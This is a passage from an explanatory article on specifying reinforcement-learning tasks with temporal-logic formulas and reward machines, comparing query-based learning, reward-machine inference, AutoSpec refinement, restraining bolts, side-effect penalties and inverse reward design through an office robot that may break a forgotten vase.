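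3. The program picks a rival formula and searches for a trace that satisfies one of the two and violates the other. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the program discards the rival.
4. The designer labels the trace. The program removes every formula that disagrees with the label, and if the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has no distinguishable rival left.

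Suppose the hypothesis is F p and F d, and the rival is F (p and F d). The program finds the trace {d}, {p}, in which the robot visits the desk before it has the parcel. The designer rejects the trace, which rules out the hypothesis and every other formula that accepts that trace. Later the program might compare the parcel formula with one that also forbids the wet floor after delivery, and show the designer {p}, {d}, {w}. A designer who never considered what the robot does after delivery now has to decide, so the method can repair an omission as well as a badly written formula.

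Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, 20 of them with arbitrary traces and 16 in four standard environments where the program showed only traces the agent could produce. They ran it five times per target, and it found a formula equivalent to the target every time. It chose from as many as 5.1 million candidates. Including the initial sample, it needed an average of 16.2 labels for arbitrary traces and 12.5 in the environments. For the largest targets, the average was 20.9 labels and the maximum was 32.

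The comparison with every rival is essential. Another version of the program stopped once the three highest-ranked rivals produced no new question, which saved at most 3.8 labels per run on average. Depending on how it ranked the rivals, it found the target in 64 to 100 of 100 runs with arbitrary traces and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. With arbitrary traces, 60 random tests per formula caught all 44 of the resulting errors. In the environments, 300 random test runs per formula exposed only 21 of 135 wrong formulas, because random behaviour rarely produced a trace on which the wrong formula and the target disagreed. A trace that the program constructs to separate two formulas is therefore much more informative in the environments than a random one.

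The designer can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". When the program used hints to exclude candidates, correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16 per cent, but wrong hints cut the success rate to between 54 and 74 per cent. When the program used hints only to decide which candidates to compare first, wrong hints never prevented it from finding the target.

These results have two limits. The designer in the tests was a program that knew the target and never made a mistake, and Roy and Huang leave tests with people to future work. The number of candidates also grows seven- or eightfold with each unit of formula size. Size counts propositions and operators, with "not w" as one unit. The parcel formula has size 7, the largest in the tests. Adding the vase raises the size to 11, which would mean billions of candidates.

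### Learning the reward machine from rewards

The designer may have no formula, only an environment that already rewards the right behaviour. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), the agent infers the reward machine while it learns to act. It starts with a guess and trains on it with QRM. Whenever an episode brings rewards that the current machine does not predict, the program stores the episode, looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored episodes, and continues training with that one.

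In one task, a car has to drive from A to B. At each intersection, it must stop for exactly one time step on an ordinary road and must not stop on a priority road. It receives a reward of 1 if it arrives without breaking these rules and 0 otherwise. Over ten runs, the method found optimal policies within 100,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learning with a record of past labels and a hierarchical method both still received almost no reward after two million. The method needed 150,000 steps in an office grid and 400,000 in a Minecraft grid.

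The basic method converges to an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough, but the length used in the proof is far too long to be practical. For an office of 108 squares and a machine with four states, it is 2¹⁰⁹ × 5 − 1, or about 3 × 10³³ steps. The office experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps. They also used a faster method to search for the machine, but this method is not guaranteed to converge.

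When the specification is incomplete, the more serious limitation is that the rewards must already reflect the whole task. The car can learn the traffic rules because someone wrote a program that checks them. If the office robot's reward does not depend on the vase, the machine it learns won't either. A person could watch each run and supply the reward instead, but that would mean watching at least 150 runs for 150,000 steps in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and at least 1,000 runs for the 400,000 Minecraft steps.

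A learned machine can also omit a requirement that the rewards do reflect. Parac and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must get coffee and then go to the office, but it can enter the office only after visiting the coffee machine. Every run that reaches the office therefore includes coffee, and the smallest machine that fits the rewards checks only for the office. In a building where the office is always open, that machine would wrongly reward the agent for going there without coffee.

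The same thing happens with distinguishing queries. In the taxi environment, Roy and Huang's program treated "deliver the passenger" and "collect the passenger, then deliver them" as equivalent, because no passenger can arrive without being in the taxi first. A designer who reuses a learned specification in a new environment should check it again there, particularly if the original environment enforced part of the task.

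### Refining a specification the agent cannot learn

AutoSpec, the system in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, changes the specification when training fails. The designer writes the task in SPECTRL, and an algorithm such as DiRL trains a policy for each edge of the abstract graph. If the policy for an edge succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec examines the recorded runs and tries four procedures in turn. It keeps the first one that raises the success rate above the threshold.

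- SeqRefine shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and adds the places where runs became unsafe to the region the agent must avoid.
- AddRefine inserts a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, which splits a long leg into two shorter ones.
- PastRefine separates the starting states that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the successful ones.
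- OrRefine adds a route through another region that is already in the graph.

The researchers built a test for each of these problems, set in buildings with several rooms. They used a threshold of 99 per cent so that every improvement would be visible, and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

| Problem | Procedure | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | SeqRefine | 15% | 85% |
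| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | SeqRefine | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some starting states | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |
| The direct path is blocked | OrRefine | 0% | success by another route |

Changing the specification can raise the measured success rate without making the robot more capable. This happens if the change removes a starting spot from which the goal is unreachable, but the robot still begins some shifts there.

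In a building with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate on a long task from nearly 0 to about 60 per cent. When the researchers placed the walls and regions at random, DiRL with AutoSpec reached about 60 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for DiRL alone, but took 390 seconds instead of 240. AutoSpec could not help LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training over all edges at once, because LSTS produced no successful runs on several edges for AutoSpec to use.

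The last test used PandaGym, a simulated robot arm. The arm had to move to a red region and then a green one, with an invisible wall in the way. SeqRefine removed the part of the red region behind the wall, and PastRefine kept the positions in the red region from which the arm could reach the green one. Both changes improved performance, which suggests the procedures are not limited to flat floor plans.

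The researchers prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, but this guarantee does not cover requirements the designer forgot to include. The robot that breaks the vase delivers reliably, so AutoSpec never starts. If some other problem did trigger it, AddRefine might place a waypoint in the middle of the successful runs, which pass through the vase. The refined specification would then require the robot to keep using that route.

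### Combining the formula with another objective

Restraining bolts, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, are formulas that someone adds to an agent that already has its own reward. As Verma, Shah and colleagues explain in *Perfect Observability is a Myth* (2021), the designer of the bolt pairs each formula with a reward. The agent earns its usual reward plus the reward for each formula it satisfies, and its state includes the state of every formula's automaton. The bolt can use propositions that the agent's sensors cannot detect. In a hospital, for example, a human guard may know which people have high security clearance and tell a guard robot not to check them, although the robot cannot recognise clearance itself.

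This lets a designer add a forgotten requirement without rewriting the original reward, but the agent can still trade one reward for the other. Suppose the robot earns 1 on delivery, and a bolt adds r at the same moment if the vase is intact. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.531 and the 11-move detour is worth 0.349 × (1 + r). The designer again has to choose a weight, because the robot takes this detour only if r is above 0.52, and would take a 15-move detour only if r were above 1.32.

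Verma and colleagues tested bolts whose propositions came from imperfect image classifiers. The agent received a small penalty whenever a classifier was only moderately confident that a proposition was true. On a 6-by-6 grid, agents learned to follow all four constraints, such as staying on the edge or visiting the top right corner only once. One constraint let the agent visit either of two corners. The classifier for the bottom left corner was never more than 87 per cent confident, and the agent chose the top right. This makes its compliance easier to verify, but the quality of the classifiers also influences which of two equally acceptable behaviours the agent learns. In the video game Breakout, where the constraint was to clear the left column of bricks, training failed altogether.

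LTL-constrained policy optimisation, the problem that CyclER addresses, avoids the trade-off by treating the formula as a constraint. The agent maximises an ordinary reward, but only among policies that satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability. The designer can then use the reward for matters of degree, such as speed or energy use.

The robot's behaviour can depend on which requirement is the constraint and which is in the reward. Suppose the parcel formula is the constraint, and the reward includes a penalty for breaking the vase. If each move again carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a skid, the satisfaction probability is 0.993 for the short route and 0.989 for the detour. The constraint then forces the robot to take the short route, however large the vase penalty. If the constraint instead requires a satisfaction probability of at least 0.98, both routes qualify, and the penalty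 can affect which one the robot takes. The designer could also put the vase in the constraint, but both approaches require the designer to have thought of the vase.

Side-effect penalties are meant to cover damage that nobody thought of. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising the agent for changing its environment, and suggest comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Comparing it with the starting state would be worse, because the agent would have a reason to stop people from changing things.

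Suppose the office robot's reward on delivery is reduced by λ for each object that ends up different. The short route changes two objects, the parcel and the vase, and is worth 0.531 × (1 − 2λ). The detour changes only the parcel and is worth 0.349 × (1 − λ). The robot takes the detour if λ is above about 0.26, and it stops delivering parcels if λ is above 1. Any value in between protects the vase, along with the lamp, the laptop and every other object the robot can detect, without a proposition for each.

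The weakness is that the penalty is the same for good and bad changes. The robot loses as much reward for moving the parcel as for breaking the vase or nudging a chair. A finer measure could penalize a broken vase more than a moved chair, but somebody would have to decide how serious each change is. The robot also has to perceive the change, and it could miss that it has startled a visitor if it only tracks where objects are.

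### Treating the formula as evidence

Refining a formula or combining it with another objective takes what the designer wrote at face value. Inverse reward design, as Shah and colleagues describe it, instead infers what the user really wants from the rewards the user wrote for particular environments. The methods they survey cover only rewards that depend on the current state, but the reasoning also applies to formulas.

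Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the designer caring about the vase. If the vase stood in a corner when the designer wrote the parcel formula, the designer would have been content with the formula whether or not they cared, because the robot never went near the vase. The formula is therefore no evidence about the vase, and the probability stays at 0.5. Suppose instead that the vase stood on the short route, and the designer watched the robot break it and kept the formula. If only one in ten designers who care about the vase would do that, but all those who don't care would, the probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent.

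In the first case, a robot that uses minimum regret would score 0 for the short route and 1 for the detour, so if someone later moved the vase, the robot would go around it. A robot that takes the formula literally would drive through the vase. Minimum regret therefore addresses a problem that testing cannot, since the omission has no effect until the office changes.

The robot still needs a reason to consider vases. If the parcel formula is the only candidate intention, the robot has nothing to be uncertain about. A designer could tell the robot to avoid anything that was not there when the designer wrote the formula, but people bring new things into an office every day, so the robot might soon have nowhere to drive.

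### When the vocabulary is too small

Most of these remedies work only if the propositions can express the missing requirement. Every formula has the same truth value on two runs with the same trace, so considering five million formulas instead of one doesn't help to tell those runs apart. If v is not in the vocabulary, demonstrators who walk around the vase produce the same traces as ones who kick it over, and no distinguishing query can show the designer a broken vase. Shah and colleagues assume in both papers that the propositions and the labelling function are known, and Parac and colleagues also start from a known set of propositions.

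Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, go further and learn the labelling function along with the reward machine. They observe no rewards or labels, only how an expert with an optimal policy acts after different histories. If the expert heads from the same spot to the parcel after one history and to the desk after another, the two histories must lead to different states of the machine. A solver then searches for labels and transitions that send every such pair of histories to different states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) presents an earlier framework that also works without observing rewards or machine states.

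Shehab and colleagues prove that the histories need be no longer than the number of environment states times the square of the largest number of machine states the designer allows. For the office, that is 108 × 4² = 1,728 steps. The program also needs a model of the environment and an expert who already does the whole task correctly.

The method doesn't require anyone to name the propositions in advance, but the state must still record the relevant facts. If the state holds only the robot's position, no labelling of states can reveal whether the vase is broken. A detour around the vase is also harder to detect than a change of destination. If an expert makes the same detour with and without the parcel, the program has no pair of histories to separate, so the vase can affect only the rewards that a later step infers.

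Designers can at least detect a missing proposition by having people judge recordings of runs instead of traces. Suppose a colleague watches two deliveries, approves the one in which the robot brushes past the vase, and rejects the one in which it knocks the vase over. Both runs have the same trace, so no formula agrees with both verdicts. If the two runs were in the initial sample, Roy and Huang's program would find no consistent candidate and report failure. Unless the colleague made a mistake, the vocabulary lacks a proposition that matters to the task. The designer can then ask what was wrong with the second run, add v, and build a detector for it.

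This check takes little extra work, because the designer should be watching test runs anyway. It catches only problems that occur during those runs, so they should include rearranged furniture, unfamiliar objects and people who get in the way.
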